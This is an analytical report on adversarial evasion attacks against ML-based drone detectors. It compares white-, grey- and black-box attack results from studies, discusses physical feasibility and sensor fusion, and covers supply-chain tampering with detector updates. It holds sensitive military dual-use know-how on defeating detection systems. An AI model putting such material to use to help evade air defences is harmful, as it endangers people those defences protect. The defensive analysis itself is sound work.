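An attacker with a software development kit that runs the model but hides its weights can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and reading the new score. For a picture with about a million pixels, at 100 runs a second, this takes almost three hours, and he has to repeat it after each step of the search. With the weights, he could compute the gradient in a fraction of a second. Better query methods change many pixels at once and need far fewer runs, so hiding the weights slows this attacker down but does not stop him.

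### Five radio detectors and four kinds of attacker

Gazit and colleagues imagined an attacker who wants to get one drone past a radio detector while other drones transmit nearby. He chooses his own drone's channel but has no control over the others. A separate transmitter sends a disturbance alongside the drone's normal signals. The researchers designed the disturbance to lower the detector's score for the attacker's drone without changing its scores for the other types.

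The researchers trained the target detectors on 40 per cent of their recordings of four DJI drones and the surrogates on another 40 per cent, so that the two groups shared no training data. They kept the remaining 20 per cent for testing. They then calculated disturbances for the Mavic 2 Zoom at four levels of attacker knowledge, capped the power of each one well below that of the drone's own signal, and added it to the recordings by computer. The table gives the average precision (AP) for the Mavic 2 Zoom, averaged over the five detectors.

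| What the attacker has | Average AP | Lowest and highest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Random noise | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |
| The target's weights (white-box) | 0.03 | 0.00–0.08 |
| One surrogate with the target's architecture (grey-box) | 0.49 | 0.35–0.62 |
| Surrogates of all five architectures | 0.35 | 0.23–0.54 |
| Surrogates of the four other architectures (black-box) | 0.52 | 0.33–0.64 |

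Random noise had no effect, so the disturbance's shape, not its power, caused the detectors to fail. With the weights, the attack made all five detectors miss the Mavic 2 Zoom almost completely, and three scored zero.

In this simulation, an attacker who had stolen nothing, and whose surrogates did not include the target's architecture, still cut the AP from 0.94 to 0.52. That is 47 per cent of the reduction possible with the weights, so keeping the file secret does not make a detector safe. Stealing the weights still gave the attacker a large advantage, because a detector with an AP of 0.52 finds many signals, and the weights made it possible to cut the AP to 0.03, which left the detector useless against that drone.

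Knowing only the architecture appears to have helped very little, since the average AP was 0.49 under the grey-box attack and 0.52 under the black-box attack. The comparison is uneven, though, because the grey-box attacker had one surrogate and the black-box attacker had four. The black-box attacker even did better against two of the five detectors, YOLOv9 and YOLOv11. A fairer test compares an attacker who had surrogates of all five architectures with one who had all but the target's. Adding the target's own architecture lowered the AP for every detector, and the average fell from 0.52 to 0.35. A thief who recovers the architecture but not the weights, as researchers did by measuring the electromagnetic field of a running chip, might gain about this much. The attack would still be much less effective than the white-box attack, because a second network with the same architecture and similar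 training data ends up with different weights.

The attacker without the weights was also unusually well informed. He trained his surrogates on recordings of the same drones, made with the same receiver in the same shielded room, and he knew exactly how the detector turned a signal into a picture. A real outsider would have to guess most of this, so the experiment probably understates how much stolen weights help. But an army without the weights could train many more surrogates than a university laboratory, on much more varied data, which would make the weights less of an advantage. No published experiment on drone detectors measures either effect.

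The disturbance mostly left the other drones visible. Their AP averaged 0.98 without an attack, 0.94 to 0.95 when the attacker used surrogates, and 0.88 in the stronger attack, which used the weights. Operators who see other drones come and go as usual have no particular reason to suspect they are missing one. Ordinary jamming is easier to notice because it tends to hide everything on the channel.

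### The live test

Gazit and colleagues also transmitted a disturbance through the air in their live tests with the Mavic 2 Zoom at 3, 5 and 7 metres. They used the version they prepared on surrogates of all five architectures, not the one calculated from the targets' weights. They measured the missed detection rate at a fixed threshold of 0.4 and recorded the undisturbed and attacked signals one after the other.

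Under attack, the detectors missed an average of 96 per cent of the drone's signals, compared with about 3 per cent without the attack. They missed every signal in ten of the fifteen combinations of detector and distance. The lowest missed detection rate was 71.5 per cent, for YOLOv9 at 3 metres, but YOLOv9 missed every signal at 5 and 7 metres. Faster R-CNN missed between 87.5 and 90.7 per cent. For the other three drones, the average missed detection rate rose only from about 6 to 8 per cent.

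This looks much stronger than the simulated result with the same surrogates, where the detectors kept an average AP of 0.35. But the two results use different measures. AP takes all thresholds into account, while a system in use has only one, so an attack can defeat the system without lowering AP. Suppose a detector gives 100 drone signals a score of 0.9 each and never scores background noise above 0.2. If an attack lowers all the drone scores to 0.35, the AP is still 1, because a threshold of 0.3 would separate the drone signals from the noise without error. At a threshold of 0.4, however, the detector misses every signal. Other differences between the simulated and live set-ups may also have played a part.

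At these distances, the weights could have added at most about four percentage points to the average missed detection rate. This does not show that a theft adds nothing, because Gazit and colleagues published live results for only one kind of attacker, who had a surrogate of the right architecture and recordings made with the defender's equipment. They reported no live test of the white-box attack or of the black-box attack, which was the weakest in simulation.

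Whether raising the missed detection rate from 96 to 100 per cent helps an attacker depends on how the system turns detections into alarms. At about 8.5 milliseconds a picture, a drone that is in range for 100 seconds appears in roughly 11,700 pictures. If it transmits once in each and the detector misses 96 per cent, about 470 detections remain. A system that raised an alarm after a single detection would notice the drone almost at once, but it would also raise an alarm at every false detection. A system that required 30 detections within one second would get about five and raise no alarm. Under that rule, the attacker gains little from the increase and may already succeed at 80 per cent.

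### Drones that the attack did not hide

For the other three drones, the published results cover only the attacker with surrogates of all five architectures, and only in simulation. These results vary much more.

| Drone | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrice 600 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Mavic Air | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
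| Mavic Pro | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Without an attack, the average AP for these three drones was between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the detector. The attack therefore did almost nothing to hide the Mavic Pro from YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, although it hid it fairly well from YOLOv11. Gazit and colleagues describe the results for the other drones as similar to those for the Mavic 2 Zoom. This is true of the average for the Mavic Air but not of the Mavic Pro.

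This unevenness is a serious problem for an attacker without a copy, who does not know which detector the other side uses and so cannot tell whether his disturbance will work or only add a transmission for the defenders to find. With a copy, he can test versions of the disturbance first and discard those that fail. He can do this without gradients, as long as he can run the detector.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) supports this view with a far larger experiment in another field, covering 60 detectors of faked images and all 3,540 ways of pairing a surrogate with a different target. Attacks transferred better when the two shared a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, or were trained on the same data. Which mattered more depended on the attack method. A target that resisted attacks made using one surrogate was often vulnerable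 to those made using another, so an average over many pairs can make a detector look safer than it is. The study therefore also tested how each target fared against its most effective surrogates, and found weaknesses even where surrogate and target were not closely matched.

An outsider cannot make that choice, because he does not know in advance which surrogate works best. The finding is still a reason for defenders not to rely on secrecy just because an attack built on one surrogate failed against their detector. It also suggests that a stolen copy could be useful to an attacker simply for choosing among attacks he has prepared on his own models.

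### Camera detectors

The nearest equivalent for cameras is Quaranta's (2025) master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, which he did at the European missile maker MBDA. He trained three generations of YOLO on 3,997 drone pictures, then covered the drones in 100 test pictures with computer-generated patterns. The pictures were fairly easy because he left out those in which the drone was very small. Before the attack, the detectors found between 91 and 96 per cent of the drones.

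When Quaranta calculated a pattern from a detector's own weights, the share of drones it found fell by 41 to 63 percentage points, or 53 on average. When he tested the pattern on one of the other two YOLO generations, the average loss was 38.5 points. Plain white and random-noise coverings, which he had not optimised, reduced the share found by 22.5 points. So over 40 per cent of the loss with the detector's own weights came from merely changing how the drone looked. Preparing a pattern on a related model added 16 points to the 22.5, and having the weights added a further 14.

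These figures come from one set of patterns. The thesis reports identical results, to six decimal places, for two patterns of different colours, which suggests a copying error. Another set, without this error, gives almost the same averages, 51 points with the weights and 39 without. There were only about 100 drones, so one point is roughly one drone and small differences mean little.

Quaranta also found that patches other researchers had designed to hide people or vehicles had only a limited effect on his drone detectors. An attacker without the weights therefore seems to need a surrogate model that does the same job as the target, rather than a pattern taken from the published literature.

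*Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, reports a similar gap for images of aircraft. Its patches had an average success rate of 78.86 per cent against YOLOv8 detectors, and more than 65 per cent when patches made for one YOLOv8 variant were used against another. The variants differ mainly in size, so this is an easy test of transfer. The targets were also full-sized aircraft, which cover far more pixels than a small drone.

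Attacks transfer less well when the surrogate and target have different designs. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes patches whose effect on a camera detector an attacker can switch. In one scenario, a patch prepared on YOLOv3 succeeded in 50 per cent of cases against YOLOv5 but in 26.1 per cent against EfficientDet, which is outside the YOLO family. Attacks in the other scenarios lost a similar share of their effect. *RAID* (2025), which tested seven detectors of AI-generated pictures, found that an attack prepared on a single surrogate worked only if the target belonged to the same family.

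In light of these results, the black-box figure for radio may partly reflect how similar the detectors were. Four of Gazit and colleagues' five detectors are YOLO models, so when one of them was the target, three of the four surrogates were also YOLO models. Only Faster R-CNN had no related model among the surrogates. Its AP fell from 0.90 to 0.53, close to the average for the group, so the attack carried over to another family. This is one case, however, and the attacker had four surrogates rather than one. An army that uses an unusual architecture may gain some protection, as long as nobody steals or reconstructs it.

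Far more researchers have studied the reverse case, where a drone carries the camera. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a review from September 2026, covers patches that hide vehicles and people from such drones. The mathematics is the same, but a car seen from above is a larger and flatter target than a quadcopter against the sky, so success rates from that work do not apply to drone detection.

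### Radar and sound

A literature search found no experiment that compares attacks with and without the weights on a radar or acoustic drone detector. The nearest radar result concerns synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes simulated attacks that place extra reflectors near an object so that a network misidentifies it. Most attacks worked less well on networks other than the surrogate they were calculated from. But attacks calculated from one surrogate architecture fooled another network 76.9 per cent of the time, more often than attacks calculated from the second network's own weights.

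A white-box attacker knows strictly more than one who has only a surrogate, and he can search for an attack on the detector itself, but the weights do not guarantee that he finds the best one. The search for the best change to the input starts from one point and takes small steps, so it can get stuck on a mediocre answer. A surrogate with a simpler response may guide the search to a better one.

The result also provides little evidence about radars that look for drones, which work from tracks or from the micro-Doppler signature of turning propellers. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) studies classifiers that use micro-Doppler signatures. To evade a track-based detector like that of Tong and colleagues, an attacker would have to change how the drone flies, since the inputs are quantities such as height and speed. An attacker with a copy of the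 model could find out which manoeuvres make a drone's track resemble a bird's. This is an inference, and such a flight path might be too slow or roundabout to be useful.

The closest work on sound is *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025), which the researchers describe as the first study of attacks on acoustic localisation. In their experiment, a drone works out its own position from the sound of its propellers while a nearby loudspeaker plays interference that they calculated with full access to the model. The same kind of calculation should apply to microphones that listen for drones, because these detectors also run a trained network on recordings. But an attacker would have to disturb many microphones, some close to the drone's path, and nobody has published a test of how well that works.

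Detectors that combine sensors are in the same position. *WAVE-DETR*, a network that finds drones from pictures and sound together, was trained on more than 7,500 matched recordings and improved most over a camera alone on small drones. *WAVE-DETR Multi-Modal Visible and Acoustic Real-Life Drone Detector* (2025) lists tests against adversarial attacks as future work. Stolen weights would presumably be more valuable to an attacker who had to fool a camera and a microphone at once, since he would have to get two disturbances right, but this too is untested.

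### What else the software gives away

Using gradients to evade a detector takes skilled people, suitable recordings and a way to produce the disturbance in the real world. The rest of the stolen software can help an opponent who has none of these. The points below are inferred from how detectors work, except where a study is named.

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold knows how far he has to lower the score. Quaranta counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the drone or scored it below the threshold. With his best pattern, the success rate was 66 per cent at a threshold of 0.5, 86 per cent at 0.7 and 100 per cent at 0.9. The last figure overstates the pattern's effect, because some drones without the pattern would also score below 0.9, and the table has no row for them. Still, whether a pattern is good enough can depend on the threshold. If units adjust the threshold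 on site, a copy from the developer's server will not contain the value in use, but a captured detector may.

The preprocessing code and settings show which frequencies the system covers. Gazit and colleagues' receiver took in only the 2.4-gigahertz band, so anyone who read its software would know that a control link in another band leaves no trace in the spectrogram. An opponent who used such a link would not need to attack the network.

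The model's list of drone types is short and easy to read. An opponent could see which of its aircraft are missing, although the detector may still notice an unlisted drone and label it as another type. The list also shows which drones the defenders have collected data on. If it included a drone that the opponent had introduced a month earlier, the opponent would learn that someone had recovered a wreck or recorded its signal, and roughly when.

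A copy can reveal blind spots that even the developer has not noticed. An opponent could run thousands of recordings of its own drones through the detector and sort them by score. It might find that the model often misses one type of drone, any drone in front of buildings, or drones recorded in a particular season. Published research already shows that infrared detectors perform poorly in cluttered cities, but with a copy the opponent could test whether this one does, and how badly. It could then choose among its existing drones accordingly, without changing any of them.

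The calculation used to lower a detector's score can also raise it. The patches from the Beijing Institute of Technology caused false detections as well as missed ones. An opponent with a copy of the weights could look for cheap objects or signals that the detector mistakes for drones, then use them to waste the defenders' interceptors or teach the crew to ignore alarms.

The software also contains the rules that turn detections into alarms and, where there are several sensors, the rules for combining them. *TRIDENT* (2025) presents a drone detector that combines cameras, microphones and radio receivers, weighting each by how reliable it seems at the moment. The paper warns that an attacker who understood this weighting could make the system trust the wrong sensor, but it does not test such an attack. It deals with ordinary noise by varying the training data, which would not necessarily help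 against deliberate interference. If the attack works, the short piece of code that sets the weighting could be as useful to a thief as the networks' millions of parameters.

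## Whether evasion shown in the laboratory works in the field

Stolen weights can help a drone get past a site's defences only if the stolen model resembles the detector in use and the drone can carry or transmit the disturbance meant to fool it. The effect must also survive distance, motion and weather, and the site's other sensors must miss the drone too. Several literature searches found no published outdoor or in-flight test of an evasion attack on a drone detector, for any type of sensor. The nearest evidence comes from the reverse case, where an overhead camera views a vehicle with a printed pattern on it.

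### How closely the copy has to match

A stolen copy may be out of date by the time the thief uses it. MITRE D3FEND, an online catalogue of attack and defence techniques from the American non-profit MITRE, says in its entry *Black-Box Transfer* that attacks are likely to transfer to a model close enough to the one used to prepare them. The entry does not specify how close the models must be.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much each kind of knowledge about a network helps an attacker mislead it. They trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes, which it did with 73 per cent accuracy. They then altered the photographs to mislead it, using five levels of knowledge about the network.

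| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with an outdated copy is most like the one in the second row, because the copy has the right architecture and the current model probably learned from much of the same data. In this experiment, the second-row attacker did almost as well as one with the current weights. Gazit and colleagues' radio attack lost far more of its effect when used on a different detector from the one they had prepared it on. Their task was harder, since one disturbance had to work on many signals and leave other drones visible, whereas Zhang and colleagues could alter each photograph separately.

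Neither team tested an old version of the target itself. If a developer updates the old weights instead of training from scratch, the stolen version may resemble the new one more closely than a surrogate would. An outdated copy is therefore probably still useful, but nobody has published how quickly this usefulness declines for drone detectors.

### What a flying drone can carry

Gazit and colleagues ran their live radio test in an office, with idle drones a few metres from the antenna and a separate transmitter sending the disturbance. They set the transmitter's power to match their simulation, in which the disturbance had a tenth of the power of the drone's own signal. They also kept the drone on one channel, whereas many drones change channels in flight. The relative strength of the two signals would vary as the drone moved. A transmitter on the drone would add weight, drain the battery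 and give ordinary receivers another signal to detect.

To mislead a camera, a drone needs a surface that can carry a pattern. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes real flights in which one drone carried a printed patch in front of another that was trained to follow people. The patch drew the second drone away from the person, but its drag kept the first drone from flying fast. If a patch slowed an attacking drone from 45 to 20 miles per hour, defenders would have about 220 seconds instead of 100 to stop it over the last two kilometres.

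Small drones also have less room than cars for adversarial patterns. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, covered car roofs with printed patterns of about one square metre. A quadcopter 35 centimetres across fits into an eighth of that area, much of which is empty space between its arms.

Printing may be less of an obstacle. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours their printer could reproduce and designed a pattern from those alone. In simulation, it worked better than a pattern made from an idealised set of colours against three of six networks that outline vehicles, but worse against two of four object detectors. They tested two explanations for the improvement, and the results supported neither.

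### Distance, motion and weather

A printed pattern loses its effect with distance because each camera pixel covers more of it. Shrestha and colleagues calculate

ρ = R · g / s

where R is the number of elements across the pattern, s is the pattern's width in metres, and g is the width of the scene that one pixel covers. When ρ is above about 2, the camera blends neighbouring elements together and the finest detail disappears. Suppose a drone 35 centimetres wide carries a pattern 64 elements across, and the camera spreads 640 pixels over 10 degrees. At 100 metres ρ is 5. At 500 metres it is 25, so little of the pattern remains except its average colour. A camera that zooms in recovers the detail, but the attacker does not control the zoom.

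In three outdoor or scale-model tests of evasion, the researchers had the weights of the detector they were trying to fool, as a successful thief would.

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep with printed patches through desert and woodland while a drone filmed it from altitudes of up to 400 feet. Patches they added to the images by computer reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed patches affected the detectors only below roughly 100 feet (30 metres).

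In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a pattern succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. They then photographed printed patterns on toy-sized metal vehicles from distances matching the simulated altitudes, and none of 21 attempts succeeded. A pattern that worked 13 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of failing all 21 times, so the test cannot rule out the simulation's predicted success rate of 12 per cent. The printed test also used an object detector, while the figures of 69 and 4 per cent come from a network that outlines vehicles. Even in simulation, the pattern had barely more effect on object detectors than a control decal of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about full-sized vehicles outdoors.

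Woo and Lee had more success. They filmed real cars in sun and shade, some of them moving, from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Roof patterns lowered the detector's score to 20 to 34 per cent of its normal value in the street and 21 to 75 per cent in a car park. Woo and Lee do not report how many cars the detector missed. If a car's normal score was 0.9, the strongest effect would lower it to 0.18 and the weakest to 0.67, which would still count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5.

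Their results also show a limit to testing on a copy. On the computer, strips placed around the car lowered the score more than a roof pattern did, but outdoors the roof pattern generally worked better. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lost their effect because of small placement errors and changes in viewpoint, while the roof pattern moved with the car. A thief who compared the two only on a stolen model would have chosen the strips.

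A camera filming a moving object has many chances to detect it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack works on 99 per cent of video frames, the software still detects the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to follow it. This assumes about 30 frames a second and failures spread evenly over time. In practice misses tend to cluster, so the same 99 per cent failure rate could mean that the camera detects a drone during only one second of a 100-second approach.

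The drone's speed matters less for a radio attack. At 20 metres per second, the Doppler effect shifts a 2.45-gigahertz signal by about 160 hertz, while one pixel of Gazit and colleagues' spectrogram spans 120,000 hertz. Distance is probably the bigger problem, because a disturbance with a tenth of the drone's power fades into the background noise at a much shorter distance than the drone's own signal does. Reflections from buildings and the ground could also distort the disturbance in ways that an office test does not reproduce.

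The effect of weather is largely unknown. Woo and Lee prepared their patterns on pictures with simulated rain, snow and fog, but this made the patterns less effective at lowering the detector's score, even in simulated bad weather. The detectors also lack tests in bad weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that Anti-UAV300, a large public set of drone videos, contains only clear-weather footage, and that CST Anti-UAV has no bad-weather sequences.

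Defences also need field tests. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that researchers have tested most defences against physical attacks on drones' cameras only in simulation or controlled laboratories. It also cites printed patches that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time after their designers allowed for changes in altitude, angle and light. The field results so far therefore do not justify assuming that every printed pattern will fail.

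### What a second sensor changes

If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of drones and their misses are independent, both miss the same drone 1 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.10). How much the second detector helps against an evasion attack depends on how the two are combined. The table shows results for a hypothetical attack that makes one detector miss 96 per cent of drones, as in the live radio test, and leaves the other unaffected.

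| Rule for raising an alarm | Drones missed without an attack | Drones missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector is enough | 1% | 9.6% |
| Both detectors have to agree | 19% | 96.4% |

The attacker has to fool both detectors under the first rule but only the easier one under the second. The first rule also combines the false alarms of both detectors, and Reuter and colleagues note that operators tolerate very few. A site may therefore have to raise both thresholds and accept more missed drones.

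The 1 per cent figure is usually too optimistic because detectors tend to miss the same drones. Cueing is one reason. If a radar decides where the camera looks, the camera never examines a drone that the radar has missed, so the site behaves as in the second row. Shared conditions are another. Suppose one drone in ten flies low in front of trees, where each detector misses 55 per cent, and each misses 5 per cent of the rest. Each detector still misses 10 per cent overall. But even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss

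0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 3.3 per cent

of all drones, more than three times the simple estimate. For an opponent who always flies low in front of trees, the figure is 30 per cent.

Sensors in different places share fewer of these conditions. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) describes an outdoor flight in which radio sensors spread around a field located the drone best on the part of the route where a radar in one corner performed poorly. The radar compensated for dropouts and errors in the radio data. However, the radio sensors could help only because the drone was transmitting.

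Most experiments on attacking combined sensors concern self-driving cars. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on one sensor at a time in five models that combine a camera and a radar. Even moderate disturbance of the camera seriously damaged the results, while disturbing the radar did much less harm. The models relied mainly on the camera, whose pictures contain far more data than the radar's few points, so the intact radar could not make up for the loss. A drone detector that fuses sensors in one network might have the same weakness, and a thief with its weights could find out which sensor it relies on.

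Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors. They argue that the logic for reconciling conflicting sensors can become a point of failure. In their simulation, an infrared laser combined with false laser-scanner signals made the system detect an object that was not there. They also found few studies of attacks on combined sensors and little real-world testing. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about combining sensors and recommend mixing sensor types, sampling rates and image resolutions. The two positions are compatible, because separate detectors that can each raise an alarm are harder to fool than one network that relies on a single sensor.

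### Cheaper ways to avoid detection

Zhang and colleagues, the clearest sceptics about evasion attacks, conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. In a simulation of ground-imaging radar, one of their examples, foot-wide reflectors on top of vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, but the reflectors also show up as bright spots that can prompt a closer look. An opponent who could transmit false radar signals could also fool human analysts, so he would have no reason to target only the software.

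*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also questions academic attacks, which often ignore operational conditions. According to the paper, ordinary hacking of a system's AI components is often more practical if the attacker already has access. An intruder who can copy a model may therefore do more harm by changing it.

Neither study deals with drone detectors, but fibre-optic drones support the sceptics' argument because they don't require a stolen model. They evade counter-drone technology and enjoy "relatively unrestricted access on the battlefield", according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*, which Small Wars Journal (2025) also published. RBC-Ukraine's *Electronic warfare fails* (2026) reported that one reached the outskirts of Kharkiv in February 2026. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of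 up to 50 kilometres and reports that Hezbollah is adopting the weapon.

Flying low is also inexpensive, and publications from groups such as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, already describe how it hides small drones from radar.

Fibre-optic drones are bigger and more expensive than ordinary ones, according to an analyst quoted in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*. Chinese factories still make most of the components that Ukrainian producers need for them, according to The Moscow Times' *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (2026). Radio-silent drones can also be found by other means. CEPA reports a Ukrainian unit's claim that its mobile radar detects fibre-optic drones several kilometres away, although such radars have limited range. The Ukrainian company Kara Dag is developing a detection system that combines sound and images (Euromaidan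 Press, *Forbes* (2025)).

As more drones fly without emitting radio signals, defenders rely more on microphones, cameras and radar, which often use trained models to detect drones. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, lists experimental AI-assisted detection among the countermeasures. Fibre-optic control, which needs no radio link, may therefore make a stolen radio-detection model less valuable and a stolen acoustic or camera model more valuable.

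### What a copy adds to the cheap methods

The main reply to the sceptics is that an opponent with a copy of the model can rehearse attacks unseen. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Verify Attack*, an attacker with an offline copy can check that an attack works, wait, and then use it against many devices that run the same model. MITRE D3FEND's *Full AI Model Access* lists this as a reason to steal a model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written about AI for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. These sources describe what an attacker could do and how to prepare for it, but do not measure how much a theft helps the attacker.

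A thief can also use the stolen copy to rehearse the methods that sceptics consider sufficient. Finding the drone types and backgrounds that the copy handles worst takes only recordings, with no printed pattern or extra transmitter, so most of the physical obstacles disappear. But the recordings have to resemble what the defenders' sensors would pick up, and tests on the copy cannot show where a hill blocks a radar's view or whether the defenders have sensors that the thief does not know about.

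The value of a stolen model to an attacker depends partly on the price of his drones. Suppose a site stops 90 per cent of attacking drones, each independently of the others. An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance that at least one gets through has to send 22. If a stolen copy of the detection model helped him find conditions in which the site stopped only 70 per cent, he would need only seven. That would save him 15 drones, worth $7,500 at $500 each or $750,000 at $50,000 each. An attacker using cheap quadcopters may find it easier to send more of them than to steal and study a model. Theft is more worthwhile for an attacker who has few drones or expensive ones, or who can use the same finding at many sites.

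The sceptics are therefore probably right about sites that rely on radio detection alone, since a radio-silent drone evades it without anyone stealing a model. Their case is weaker for sites that use trained models to find such drones.

It is unclear whether any army has deliberately exploited the weaknesses of a trained drone detector in combat. Accounts of fibre-optic drones do not settle the question, because a drone without a radio link would escape a signature library as easily as a trained detector. It is hard to tell from a single missed drone why it was missed, and both sides have reasons to keep quiet about a method that works. Better evidence would be a sudden rise in misses of one drone type at several sites with the same detector, while other detectors still found it. The defenders would need recordings from a second sensor to notice this.

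## Tampering with training data, software libraries and updates

The companies and servers through which a drone detector can leak can also pass on a corrupted one. Unlike theft, tampering can change what every unit in the field reports. *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (Paulus, 2025), a study for the German think tank SWP, describes three ways an attack can reach soldiers through the software supply chain. The attacker can alter the finished product or an update, alter a component the maker builds in, or misuse access the maker has given to a service provider. An altered component is the hardest to notice, because the attacker never has to enter the maker's own systems.

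### From public dataset to fielded unit

Suppose a contractor building a camera detector downloads a public set of drone pictures and a network that someone else has already trained on ordinary photographs, as Gazit and colleagues did for their radio detectors. A subcontractor labels the contractor's own footage. The contractor trains the network further with an open-source library, free code that volunteers or companies maintain in public, and adds preprocessing code and thresholds. Its server then sends the package to depots, which install it on units in the field.

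The middle column of the table is inferred from how developers work. None of the real incidents in the last column involved a drone detector.

| Stage | What an attacker could insert | Nearest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Pictures or recordings with false labels | Experiments |
| Pretrained model | Weights with a hidden response, or commands that run when a program opens the file | Experiments |
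| Open-source library | Code that runs on the developer's computers | XZ Utils and Ultralytics, both 2024 |
| Subcontractor | False labels, altered recordings or altered code | Inference |
| Update server | A false update, or extra code in a genuine one | Quantum Systems, 2026 |
| Download site | Replaced firmware | CubePilot, 2026, with no altered firmware confirmed |

### The false update at Quantum Systems

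The German drone maker Quantum Systems found intruders in its network in late October 2026 and confirmed the attack on 12 November. Its QBase software plans drone missions and controls the drones from the ground. These drones include the Vector, which Ukraine uses for reconnaissance and the German armed forces fly under the name Falke.

TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* relays a report by the German magazine Der Spiegel that the intruders placed harmful code on an internal server, disguised as an ordinary QBase update. The code spread to servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, where security checks caught it before it reached any aircraft. It could have allowed affected installations to receive unauthorised instructions. The Bundeswehr suspended operations with all its Quantum Systems drones while the authorities assessed the damage.

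Accounts differ on who noticed the suspicious update. Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona*, a Polish summary of the Spiegel report, says checkers became suspicious because nobody had scheduled an update. TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* reports that the alarm was raised inside the company and that it is unclear how many customers installed the file. A similar attack on another supplier might also fail if the customers' own checks caught this one. If only the company noticed, its customers depended on a quick warning from a firm that was dealing with intruders at the time.

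An update that arrives on an unexpected day is easy to question. The checkers would have had less reason to look if the intruders had waited for the next planned release or added their code to it. Paulus describes a more successful attack from 2019–20, in which Russian spies broke into the American software company SolarWinds. They used one of its updates to collect data inside the agency that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, without having to break through the agency's own strict defences.

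Quantum Systems has confirmed the intrusion but not the suspension. Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*, which relays the Financial Times, cites two people familiar with the matter as the source for the suspension and describes it as a precaution. A third person said that the company had told customers about a malicious file on its QBase update server. Two publications therefore reported both the false update and the suspension, though they may have spoken to the same people. Germany's defence ministry did not comment, as Abendzeitung's *Bayerischer Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff* (2026) also notes. The company says its drones are safe to operate, which fits the report that the code never reached an aircraft. Prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating unknown suspects, according to dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach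 Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026).

QBase is planning and control software, not a drone detector, and none of these accounts mentions a trained model. The case is relevant because a detector's updates would travel the same way, from the maker's server to the army's servers and then to the equipment. It also shows that a failed attack can do harm. The attackers reached no aircraft, but according to the Financial Times the suspension kept Quantum Systems out of an exercise with the Bundeswehr. Suspending a drone detector would do more harm, because the base would lose its warning of attacks. Its commander would have to decide whether to keep using a detector he did not trust.

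### What an update can change

A counter-drone update can change much more than the trained model. Manufacturers' Monthly's *DroneShield upgrades counter-drone software* (2026) describes a quarterly release from the Australian company that enlarged the library of radio transmitters its RfAI software recognises. The release also enabled the camera and sensor-fusion software to classify fixed-wing drones. It added rules that mark drones as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, partly by serial number, and a setting for jamming power in each frequency band.

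An attacker who controlled a detector's update channel could raise a threshold, delete a library entry or add a hostile drone to the list of friendly ones, all without understanding neural networks. These changes take up a few bytes and leave the weights as they were, so comparing the weights with the developer's original would not reveal them. Frequent updates keep a detector current and make stolen copies go out of date, but they also give an attacker more chances to tamper with it.

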